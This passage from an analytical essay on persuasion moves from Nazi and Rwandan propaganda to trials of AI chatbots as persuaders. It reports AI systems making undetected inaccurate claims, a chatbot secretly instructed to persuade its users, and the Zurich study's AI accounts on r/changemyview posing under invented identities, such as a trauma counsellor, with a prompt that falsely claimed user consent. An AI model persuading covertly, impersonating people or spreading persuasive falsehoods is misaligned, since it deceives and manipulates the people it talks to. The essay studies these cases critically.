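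Their method would also miss any effect that spread evenly across the country. If newspapers had carried a speech to every county, visited and unvisited counties would have changed by the same amount. Selb and Munzert think this unlikely, because the public media were mostly hostile to Hitler and the Nazis' own national paper sold few copies. When they widened the area that counted as exposed from 5 to 50 kilometres around a venue, effects faded with distance.

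Other Nazi propaganda may have worked better. *Going Viral* (2025), a study of Nazi marches through Hamburg, finds that the marches raised average support for the party but also divided the city, with some areas turning away from the Nazis and others voting for them in greater numbers. Unlike a speech in a hall, a march shows onlookers how many people already support the party. That might explain why marches changed how people voted when speeches did not, though the two studies also differ in place and data.

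### German radio before and after January 1933

The Nazis had little access to radio while they were competing for votes. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) studied how radio affected support for the party. They predicted signal strength in each area from how radio signals weaken as they travel, and compared areas with better and worse access.

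While Germany's democratic governments controlled political news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could receive radio. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and the stations turned to Nazi propaganda, the effect reversed, and radio helped the party in the last competitive election, that March. The government controlling the stations had changed, but radio's persuasiveness as a medium and listeners' standards of argument can't have changed much in those few weeks. Aune's complaint about Farrell applies here, since a study of this forum that ignored who owned the transmitters would have missed the main cause.

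The effect of radio propaganda also depended on its listeners. Adena and colleagues found that once the Nazi dictatorship was in place, antisemitic broadcasts led ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities. The broadcasts had their greatest effect where antisemitism had historically been strong, and they backfired where it had been weak.

The comparison between towns is good evidence against the idea that a message has the same power over every audience. A persuader with more of whatever made the Nazi broadcasters persuasive might have done even worse in the towns where their broadcasts backfired. But the comparison is weaker evidence for the norms account than it first appears, because it cannot separate two ways a town's history of antisemitism could affect its residents. It could work through a norm, meaning what residents expected their neighbours to tolerate, or through their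 private hatreds, which are not norms.

### How RTLM spread violence in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority, who had just seized the government, led a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi minority. They and their followers killed at least 500,000 Tutsi. The radio station RTLM, which members of the same movement had founded the year before, called Tutsi cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them. An international tribunal later found the station's founders guilty of instigating genocide.

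Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to estimate how much of the violence the station caused. The extremists may have put their transmitters where people already supported them, so villages near a transmitter could have been more violent anyway. But a hill can block the signal to one village and not to its neighbour, for reasons unrelated to politics. He predicted reception across the country in squares 90 metres wide, then compared villages within the same commune, the next larger administrative unit, allowing for their altitude and distance from a transmitter.

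To measure participation, Yanagizawa-Drott counted the people whom local courts later prosecuted: about 77,000 for organised violence, mostly by militias, and about 433,000 for violence as individuals. For 1,065 villages, the core of the calculation was:

log(people prosecuted + 1) = β × (share of the village with reception) + controls

The estimates of β were close to 0.5. Going from no reception to full reception therefore multiplied the number of people prosecuted by about *e*^0.5, or 1.65. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants nationwide to the broadcasts, roughly 10% of the total. The share was 29% for militia violence and 6.5% for violence by individuals.

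Radio of any kind might have increased violence, or made prosecution more likely afterwards. Yanagizawa-Drott tested this with Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme government station, and found no detectable effect. However, the test does not isolate the effect of what the stations said, because listeners considered RTLM a credible source of news and were suspicious of Radio Rwanda.

Most of RTLM's effect on militia violence came through neighbouring villages. Militia violence in a village rose when more people within 10 kilometres could hear the station, whether or not the village itself could. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 22,000 militia participants to RTLM, some 16,000 of them to this spread between villages and 6,000 to reception in their own village. Violence by individuals did not spread in this way.

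Errors in the reception map could have created a false appearance of spread between villages, because a village near others with good reception is more likely to have had reception itself, even if the map misses it. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that errors of a realistic size would produce a coefficient of about 0.16 for nearby reception. The actual estimate was 2.04, with a lower bound of 0.53.

The pattern resembles the two-step flow. Yanagizawa-Drott cites interviews with killers suggesting that the radio stirred up some local leaders and young militia members, who then went from place to place recruiting others. One killer recalled that the enthusiasm of men arriving from outside was "the toughest pressure the organization put on us".

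Some of this pressure relied on force, so it was not persuasion in the sense used here. RTLM told listeners that the authorities would not punish them for killing or looting, and that Hutu who refused to take part were accomplices of the enemy. The threat was real, since militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutu who opposed the campaign. A listener could have joined in out of hatred, greed, fear, or a belief that everyone now accepted the killing, and prosecution records cannot show which.

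As in Germany, the broadcasts' effect depended on the audience's circumstances. It was about half as large where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher. Yanagizawa-Drott had considered that schooling might instead strengthen the effect, because Rwandan schools taught ethnic stereotypes that could have prepared pupils for the broadcasts. A likely explanation is that people who could read had access to other accounts of events in the country's independent newspapers.

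### Straus's objection

The political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the popular idea of a "radio machete" in a 2007 article. He examined who could hear RTLM, what it broadcast and when, and when and where the violence began. He also interviewed more than 200 perpetrators, most of whom said that radio was not the main reason they had joined attacks. In a condensed version of the article, Straus doubts that the broadcasts directly caused the outbreak of violence across the country or most of the mobilisation that followed. The Atlantic's *Kenyan Trial Asks, Can Journalism Be a War Crime?* reports his judgement that RTLM had at worst a "second-order impact", less important than local leaders recruiting people face to face.

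In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), a later version of his argument, Straus accepts that RTLM instigated some attacks, particularly in and around the capital, and had other marginal effects that depended on circumstances.

The interviews deserve some weight, since a killer looking for an excuse could easily have blamed the radio. But people often misjudge what influenced them, and interviews are especially likely to miss influence that spread between villages. A man who joined because a militia leader came to his door would truthfully say that radio had not persuaded him, even if it had persuaded the leader.

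Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than their emphasis suggests. If the broadcasts caused 10% of participation, then 90% of it had other causes. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, discussing an earlier version of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper, points out that an estimate of the radio's effect cannot refute Straus's main claim that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. Such an estimate takes the civil war, the militias and the new government's orders as given, so it cannot show what effect the same station would have had in a country at peace.

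The 10% figure is also disputed. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, describes an article that questions whether RTLM contributed meaningfully to the genocide. Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could hear the station, but nobody has data on who listened. On average, only about a third of households in a commune owned a radio. If listening differed from reception at random, the effect of listening was probably larger than the estimate suggests, but if it differed systematically, the estimate could be too high or too low.

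### A reconciliation drama and what neighbours accept

The research so far shows that broadcasts changed conduct, but it does not show what changed in listeners' minds. Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, measured this with an experiment in Rwanda more than a decade after the genocide. The experiment randomly assigned some communities to hear a radio soap opera about two fictional villages, with messages about reducing prejudice and violence and healing trauma. The others heard a soap opera about health. Both groups listened for a year, so the difference between them reflects the reconciliation programme rather than the pleasure of following a serial.

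The programme changed listeners' behaviour and what they thought was normal or expected in their communities, but did little to change their personal beliefs. The changes covered marriage between groups, speaking up in disagreement, trust, empathy, cooperation and talking about trauma. For example, when Paluck's team gave each community a stereo and a set of tapes to share, people who had heard the health drama tended to leave the equipment with a local official, while those who had heard the reconciliation drama were more willing to argue about it and manage it together. Paluck concludes that efforts to reduce prejudice should prioritise communicating social norms over changing personal beliefs.

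This result helps decide between the norms and power accounts more directly than the size of any broadcast's effect does. On the power account, choices mostly follow from personal beliefs, so a programme that barely changed those beliefs should have barely changed behaviour. Instead, behaviour changed along with what people thought others accepted. The random assignment also rules out the possibility that more tolerant communities had chosen the more tolerant programme.

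Listeners probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because they would then have given the approved answers about their personal beliefs too, and mostly they didn't. A more serious difficulty is that Paluck randomised the programme, not listeners' perception of norms. The drama also stirred emotions and prompted group discussion, and Paluck found signs that both played a part. Either could have changed behaviour directly, and the new behaviour could then have changed how listeners perceived the norms.

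Group discussion may matter a great deal when comparing the drama with other media. People who heard it with their neighbours knew that the neighbours had heard it too, and could watch their reactions, which isn't possible with a message received in private. RTLM may have worked in a similar way. It announced publicly, day after day, that killing was permitted and expected, so each listener knew that others were hearing the same message. Paluck's experiment makes this explanation of the genocide broadcasts more plausible but can't confirm it, because a peaceful drama and a government threatening to kill dissenters are very different influences.

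### Where the power account survives

A defender of the power account can call Paluck's result successful persuasion, because the drama changed listeners' expectations about their neighbours, and those expectations are beliefs. The German and Rwandan evidence doesn't rule out this reading, which weakens any version of the norms account that treats norms as a stable barrier.

The lack of an effective reply also mattered in several of these cases. Hitler's speeches clearly helped him only when his main opponent stayed at home. Nazi radio helped the party once its rivals had lost the stations. RTLM had less effect where more people had been to school and could probably read other news. Force, money or law can give a speaker this advantage without better arguments, so it supports the power account only if "power" includes control of the channel as well as skill.

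A secondary cause can still be the one that someone is able to remove. During the genocide, Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda, asked other countries to jam RTLM. American officials declined. The Department of Defense estimated that jamming would cost about $4 million, and opponents argued that it would violate Rwanda's sovereignty and the freedom of the press. If Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is even roughly right, silencing the station at the start would have kept tens of thousands of people from taking part. In those few weeks, nobody could have changed what Rwandans expected of one another, except perhaps by broadcasting something else.

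## AI against debaters and canvassers in controlled trials

Unlike RTLM or Hitler's loudspeakers, a chatbot can reply to the person it is trying to persuade. Its persuasive power is also easier to measure, because researchers can randomly assign people to talk to it. These trials are the strongest evidence for the power account. They also let researchers measure persuasive power separately from its effect on a society, which is necessary for a fair test of the two accounts.

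### The contest

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that set AI models against increasingly skilled people. The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale of 0 to 100. A website then assigned them at random to a text conversation with a person or an AI model, without telling them which. The typical conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes, and participants then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, because answering the same question twice or enjoying a conversation might itself change people's ratings.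 A persuader's effect is the difference between the average final ratings in its group and in the control group, adjusted for initial ratings.

The AI models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the researchers instructed them to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders came in four groups. The weakest was 132 ordinary users of a survey website. To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international championship, including four world champions. Finally, they hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

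The best performers in each skilled group won prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how their persuasive effect compared with the AI's. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves, had three weeks' notice, and spent about eight paid hours on research.

| Persuader | Number | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | 6 | 12.9 |
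| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Ordinary survey users | 132 | 4.7 |

AI outperformed the elite debaters by 4.6 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of humans. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and even the best was 4 points behind the AI.

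The coached debaters in the table are the 43 of the original 56 who returned to learn from the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, they could talk to it, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any moment in those conversations and see what the AI would have said. Their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which may have been chance.

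The fourth experiment tested whether AI's lead over humans in changing opinions extends to raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser. They also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. The result may not hold for large or regular donations, because it is easier to give away a small, unexpected bonus.

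The trials also tested only typed conversations with strangers. The canvassers could not use their voices or faces, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video added little to political messages. AI's lead may not hold against friends, whose influence stood out in Erie County.

### How the number of claims affects persuasion

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test whether this difference explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues shortened and delayed the AI's replies in some conversations, to about 55 words after about 92 seconds. At that length and speed, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points (measured within the second experiment) to zero.

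The number of checkable factual claims also fell, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the slowed AI almost 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell about half as much. The slowed AI was less persuasive even though participants found it more human, so the AI's original persuasiveness probably didn't come from seeming human.

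Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect when measured on a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The association is strong, but it rests on only 13 averages, and the slowed AI differed from the ordinary one in length and speed as well as in number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell whether extra claims each add a little persuasion, raise the chance that one of them suits the listener, or simply make a case look strong.

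The debaters' results also fit the explanation imperfectly. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to each of their conversations, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about three claims to between four and five. They then tied with an AI that made about twelve. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or they had some other strength that compensated. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared humans and AI at equal numbers of claims, using all the conversations in the first two experiments, the humans were 1.4 points ahead, just short of statistical significance, so the AI's advantage seems to have come from making more claims.

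An earlier and larger set of trials supports this finding. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, using 707 political issues. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message by the same model. Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques that psychologists regard well, such as framing an argument around the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction to be persuasive.

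Another technique, showing listeners that many people already agreed, was less effective than supplying facts. This may not count against the norms account, because a chatbot's private remark that others agree is weaker evidence of what others think than the shared listening in Paluck's experiment.

The 2025 trials also weaken one argument for the power account, that the best persuader will be whoever knows most about each listener. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about participants' opinions and, in some versions, their age, gender and politics, and trained some models to use it. This increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, though a model can still adapt to what someone tells it during a conversation.

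Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Further training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least a dozen candidate replies would persuade best, and used it to choose replies for a small, freely available model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model. If small, freely available models can be made this persuasive, a few companies can't keep persuasive AI to themselves.

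### A length limit as a rhetorical norm

The cap on the AI's replies resembles the Athenian water clock, except that software imposed it, nobody told the participants about it, and they shared no expectation about how long a reply should be. The experiment therefore shows what a norm of brevity could do if a forum adopted and enforced one.

The result allows a rare direct comparison of the effects of rules and skill. The same persuader lost 4.2 points under the cap. Ordinary survey users and coached champion debaters, working under the same rules, differed by 5 points. So the cap mattered nearly as much as this difference in skill. This is good evidence that a persuader's power depends on the setting, but it doesn't show that norms matter more than power.

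Even with the length of its replies capped, the AI was as persuasive as a coached debater, and coached debaters are rare. A company could run a million capped conversations at once for a small fraction of what that many skilled people would cost, so the cap removes the AI's advantage within a conversation but not its advantage in numbers. A cap would also be difficult to enforce. The chair of a public meeting can cut off a speaker, but someone using a chatbot at home usually wants a full answer immediately and can ask for more.

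Some of the experiment's other rules may have favoured the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI text, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker who could paste from a file of prepared answers might send 300 words in a few seconds. Part of the AI's 4.6-point lead could therefore come from these rules rather than a difference in skill.

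*This House Debates AI* (2026) describes Oxford-style debates between a language model and human experts, judged by independent raters. The model won 51.2% of the time and placed sixth among 21 debaters. It scored better than the humans on clarity and confidence but about the same on evidence. Its margin was narrower than in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which fits the idea that speed helps less when debaters take formal turns, but the model, the opponents and the method of judging also differed.

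### Whether inaccuracy costs the persuader anything

The 2026 experiments cast doubt on the idea that AI persuades people by giving them true information and so leaves them better informed. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with a conversation's effect. Participants also couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Their sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

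In the 2025 trials, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points and get 30% of its claims wrong.

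The falsehoods may not have contributed to the persuasion. The researchers told one model to invent information, and it became no more persuasive. They see this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of making more claims. But the test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

In *Language models are persuasive*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford regards the 2025 findings as good news. If facts and arguments persuade people better than psychological tricks do, people are more rational than much commentary on politics suggests. He thinks models persuade in the same way as anyone else and are about as dangerous as books, which can be full of lies but which readers learn when to distrust. Participants in the trials gave the models the benefit of the doubt, and Stafford expects people to stop doing so if models turn out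 to be unreliable. Persuaders who rely on facts would then have a lasting advantage over those who contradict them.

Stafford, writing before the 2026 contest, doubted that models were capable of anything like superhuman persuasion. The defeat of the world champions counts against his doubt, at least for typed conversations. His main argument doesn't depend on that doubt, because a very persuasive system might still persuade mostly through evidence.

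The accuracy findings are a greater problem because they show that people respond to claims that *look like* evidence, which was Socrates's complaint about orators. Stafford knew of the 2025 findings and compared the models' output to bullshit, in the philosophical sense of talk produced without regard for the truth. He still expected trust to erode in the long run.

But trust falls only if people discover that a model misled them, and the participants in 2026 didn't notice while it was happening. They would have to find out later, from their own experience or from journalists, fact-checkers, opponents and friends. Stafford mentions some of these checks. His optimism about persuasion therefore depends on part of the norms account, the expectation that somebody checks what a speaker says and the public pays attention to the result.

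Distrust might also spread to accurate models. If people judge "AI" as a single source, an inaccurate model can benefit from the good reputation of accurate ones until it damages that reputation. Readers avoid this problem with books because they can tell one author or publisher from another. Until users learn to distinguish between models in the same way, the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend mostly on the companies that build it and the people who deploy it, as Hackenburg and colleagues also conclude.

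### What people think they are talking to

Some critics think trials miss how people interpret the machine. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) make this case in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, using transcripts from DebunkBot, a chatbot that Thomas Costello and colleagues built to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Surveys before and after the conversations showed that beliefs had weakened, but Wardle and colleagues wanted to know why some people had resisted.

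Each DebunkBot conversation started from the same short set of instructions. The researchers told the model which theory the person believed, how strongly, and why, and asked it to change their mind in simple language. The model produced 1.4 million words across the conversations. It often asked open questions, affirmed what people said and summarised it back to them, which are techniques counsellors use, though nobody had told the model to use them. Wardle and colleagues argue that researchers can't say exactly what the treatment was in such a trial, because each conversation went differently.

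The people who resisted often judged the chatbot before its arguments. One said the model took anything written down as the truth. Another refused to go on talking to "a pile of wires and electrical impulses", and several said that liberals program all chatbots. Wardle and colleagues call part of this pattern *negative anthropomorphism*, in which people attribute human faults such as gullibility to a machine and then dismiss it for them. A different user might regard the same words as coming from an expert that has read everything. A trial's average effect combines these reactions and cannot explain them. The failed conversations might even have strengthened some people's beliefs.

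This is close to the norms account's premise that people's shared standards determine whose reasons they accept. But the transcripts cannot show that this interpretation caused the resistance. Someone who has already decided not to change their mind may insult the machine to end the conversation.

The trialists' best reply is that random assignment doesn't require them to know what each participant thought of the machine. People who thought it stupid and people who thought it infallible ended up in both groups, so a difference between the groups still measures the conversations' average effect, including on people who resisted. Boissin and colleagues, a group that includes three of DebunkBot's creators, also reported in 2025 that conversational AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even in people who think it is human. If so, deference to machines can't be the whole explanation. Participants in the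 2026 experiments also kept some of their new opinions for months, which they probably wouldn't have done if they were merely trying to please the researchers.

The reply holds for people who take part in a paid study, but not for those who would never have started the conversation. Someone who thinks that liberals program all chatbots might still finish a paid session with one but would probably not seek out its political advice. In ordinary life, what people think of the machine can determine whether they hear its argument at all. Nearly all of this research also used English and took place in rich countries, so it provides little evidence about societies with very different expectations of machines.

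### From one conversation to a population

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who answered, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points after a median of ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision participants made about four and a half months later.

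In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after one month. A conversation in the last weeks of a campaign could therefore matter much more than one the previous winter.

A simple calculation gives the effect on average opinion in a whole population, if conversations add up and those on opposite sides cancel out:

shift = lasting effect × conversations per person × (share hearing one side − share hearing the other)

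If one adult in ten has a single conversation and nobody hears the other side, the shift after ten months is 1.9 × 1 × 0.10, or 0.19 points. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

| What changes | Calculation | Shift, in points | Can norms change this part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of adults have the conversation | 1.9 × 0.50 | 0.95 | Yes, if they make political talk with a machine normal |
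| Only 73 adults in 8,000 have it | 1.9 × 0.009 | 0.02 | Yes, if they make such talk seem odd |
| Each person has five conversations | 1.9 × 5 × 0.10 | 0.95 | Yes, through habits of asking AI about politics |
| A rival's AI reaches 8% of adults | 1.9 × (0.10 − 0.08) | 0.04 | Yes, if people expect to hear both sides |
| Human rivals reach 10% of adults | (1.9 − 0.4) × 0.10 | 0.15 | Partly, through limits on length |
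| The AI is 30% more persuasive | 2.5 × 0.10 | 0.25 | Only indirectly, through trust |
| The vote is immediately afterwards | 12.9 × 0.10 | 1.29 | Partly, through customs on late campaigning |

The figure of 73 in 8,000 people willing to discuss politics with an AI comes from Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*. It's second-hand, and people's willingness surely depends on how someone asks them, so it serves here only as an example of very low reach. The 30% increase is roughly what the 2025 trials predict for a model trained with a hundred times more computing power. Nobody has measured whether five conversations would have five times the effect of one. Later conversations might add little, or might restore an effect that would otherwise fade.

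In these examples, reach varies far more than persuasive power. Half of all adults is about 55 times as many people as 73 in every 8,000, while the AI's immediate effect was less than three times that of an ordinary survey user. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise note that digital messages usually differ much more in exposure than in persuasiveness.

This favours the norms account only if norms determine reach, and they are one of several influences on it. A company that added a political adviser to an app half the country already uses would increase the adviser's reach without first changing anyone's expectations, and a rich campaign could pay people to listen.

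Competition can also make persuasive power decisive, because when rivals reach equal numbers of people, only the difference in their persuasiveness affects the result. In the example with human rivals, the side with AI keeps a shift of 0.15 points. If both sides used equally good AI, the net shift would be zero, however persuasive the systems were. A society that expects both sides to be heard would tend towards that result, provided that both sides could afford the same systems and the suppliers let the systems argue either case.

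### Scale points are not votes

A shift of 0.19 points on a scale of agreement is a change in the average answer, so it doesn't measure how many voters changed sides. The average can rise because many people become slightly less hostile to a proposal they still reject, which changes no votes, or because a few people near the middle switch sides, which could decide a close election.

Trials during real campaigns come closer to measuring votes. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points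 on a 100-point scale, a larger effect than that of political advertising, and about a third of the increase remained a month later. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so AI persuasion can work even when people expect it.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. After a conversation with the model that supported Harris, the share choosing Harris rose by about 2.1 percentage points. The model that supported Trump raised his share by about 1.4 points. Both models also increased the stated likelihood of voting among their own candidate's supporters by a little over 2 points, mainly among those who hadn't already been certain to vote. All of these results are intentions stated within minutes of the conversation, not recorded votes.

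In Canada, a model supporting Pierre Poilievre raised his share of stated votes by 7.2 percentage points when it could use facts and evidence, but by only 2.5 when it was told to avoid them. The same restriction made no clear difference for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland. The size of the effects also varied with the issue at stake. Chatbots moved opinion by more than 10 points on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, a question most Americans had probably thought about much less than they had about Trump. This supports the modest claim that firmly held opinions are hard to change, even for a good persuader, which can be explained without reference to norms.

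Vargiu and Nai report that models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, despite instructions to stick to the facts. This pattern held across countries and models. Two campaigns using the same system might therefore mislead the public to different degrees without intending to.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that campaigns and intelligence agencies can all use these systems, yet there is no evidence of large-scale persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that AI out-persuades professionals outside the lab, but considers its present abilities surprisingly hard to judge. The reach calculation suggests one reason for the missing evidence. A shift of a fifth of a point would be far too small for ordinary opinion polls to detect, so the lack of evidence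 counts only against very large effects.

AI might also influence people who never agree to a political discussion with it. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated thousands of everyday conversations in which users asked five models for information or advice. Nobody had instructed the models to persuade, but all but three of their 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, most often an appeal to logic. Only 63% of human replies to similar questions on Reddit contained one. The audit used simulated users and counted techniques, including simple encouragement, so it can't show that anyone changed their mind. But if ordinary advice does move opinions, AI can reach far more people than would be willing to debate politics with it.

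## Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit's r/changemyview

People on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, ask for arguments, whereas researchers paid most participants in the persuasion trials to consider one. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team used AI to answer people on the forum without telling anyone. The forum had written down its norms long before, so we can identify them without relying on the experiment's results.

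### Rules that prepare people for persuasion

Members of r/changemyview post an opinion with at least 500 characters of reasoning and accept that the opinion may be flawed, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023). *Suggestion implement a change my view feature*, a proposal to copy the format on the website LessWrong, adds that posters must really hold the view and be open to changing it, and that each direct reply must challenge some part of it or ask for clarification. If a reply changes a poster's view, the poster responds with a *delta* (∆) and explains what changed. The forum displays each member's delta count, and members regard deltas as an honour.

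These rules do some of what a persuader would otherwise have to do. They discourage posts from people who would never change their minds, and challengers can learn from the 500 characters which premises a poster already accepts, which Aristotle's speaker had to find out himself. The delta also makes changing one's mind respectable. Even so, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) note in *Winning Arguments* that people often keep their views in this favourable setting. They found that success was related to the order in which challengers joined a discussion and how much they and the poster replied to each other.

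An experiment outside the forum suggests how much a persuader gains when people expect an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states. For eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary. A single open argument moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the estimated shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

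The hidden persuader brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues had chosen a topic related to everyday worries about money and work. People who did encounter its arguments still changed their views much less than those in the open conversation, perhaps because the relevant passages were typically 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of users' expectations. But to stay hidden, an AI usually has to keep its arguments short and rare. On r/changemyview, it can argue at length without arousing suspicion because everyone else does.

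### The Zurich experiment

The researchers' unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how their system worked. It skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to three conditions:

- In the *generic* condition, AI models saw only the post.
- In the *personalised* condition, another model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier contributions and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics.
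- In the *community-styled* condition, the replies came from a model that the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, and an AI judge chose the best through a knockout tournament. The team then posted the winner from one of its accounts, typically after about 15 minutes. The researchers said they read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless.

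| Type of reply | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-styled AI | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2% to 3% |

These rates come from 478 of the 1,061 posts the team replied to, because it dropped posts that were later deleted. Other counts are larger. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed a public archive of 1,532 AI comments, and 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported more than 1,700. The draft describes the experiment as still running, which may explain part of the difference.

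Many of the accounts used invented identities. The forum's moderators listed a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, in a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the comments and checked samples of its work. They found that about 43% included a first-person claim to some identity, and 65% appealed to personal experience. Even mild claims, such as working in the technology industry, were false because a program has no job or past.

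The researchers' instructions for the model that profiled posters also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes these instructions.

### Why the delta rates are weak evidence of persuasive power

The draft reports that the AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as the human baseline. But the researchers randomised posts only among the three kinds of AI reply. The baseline included every direct human reply, however little effort went into it. If a post attracts 30 human replies and its author awards one delta, the human success rate is about 3%, however good the winning reply was. The AI posted one reply per post, chosen as the best of 16 candidates, and usually posted it early.

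The researchers tried to make the comparison fairer. They reported that the AI's advantage remained after they accounted for how quickly replies arrived. They also compared the AI with individual members who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. Its personalised replies did better than about 99% of these members, and better than 98% of those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. Comparing the AI with these active members gives better evidence of its skill than comparing it with the overall baseline.

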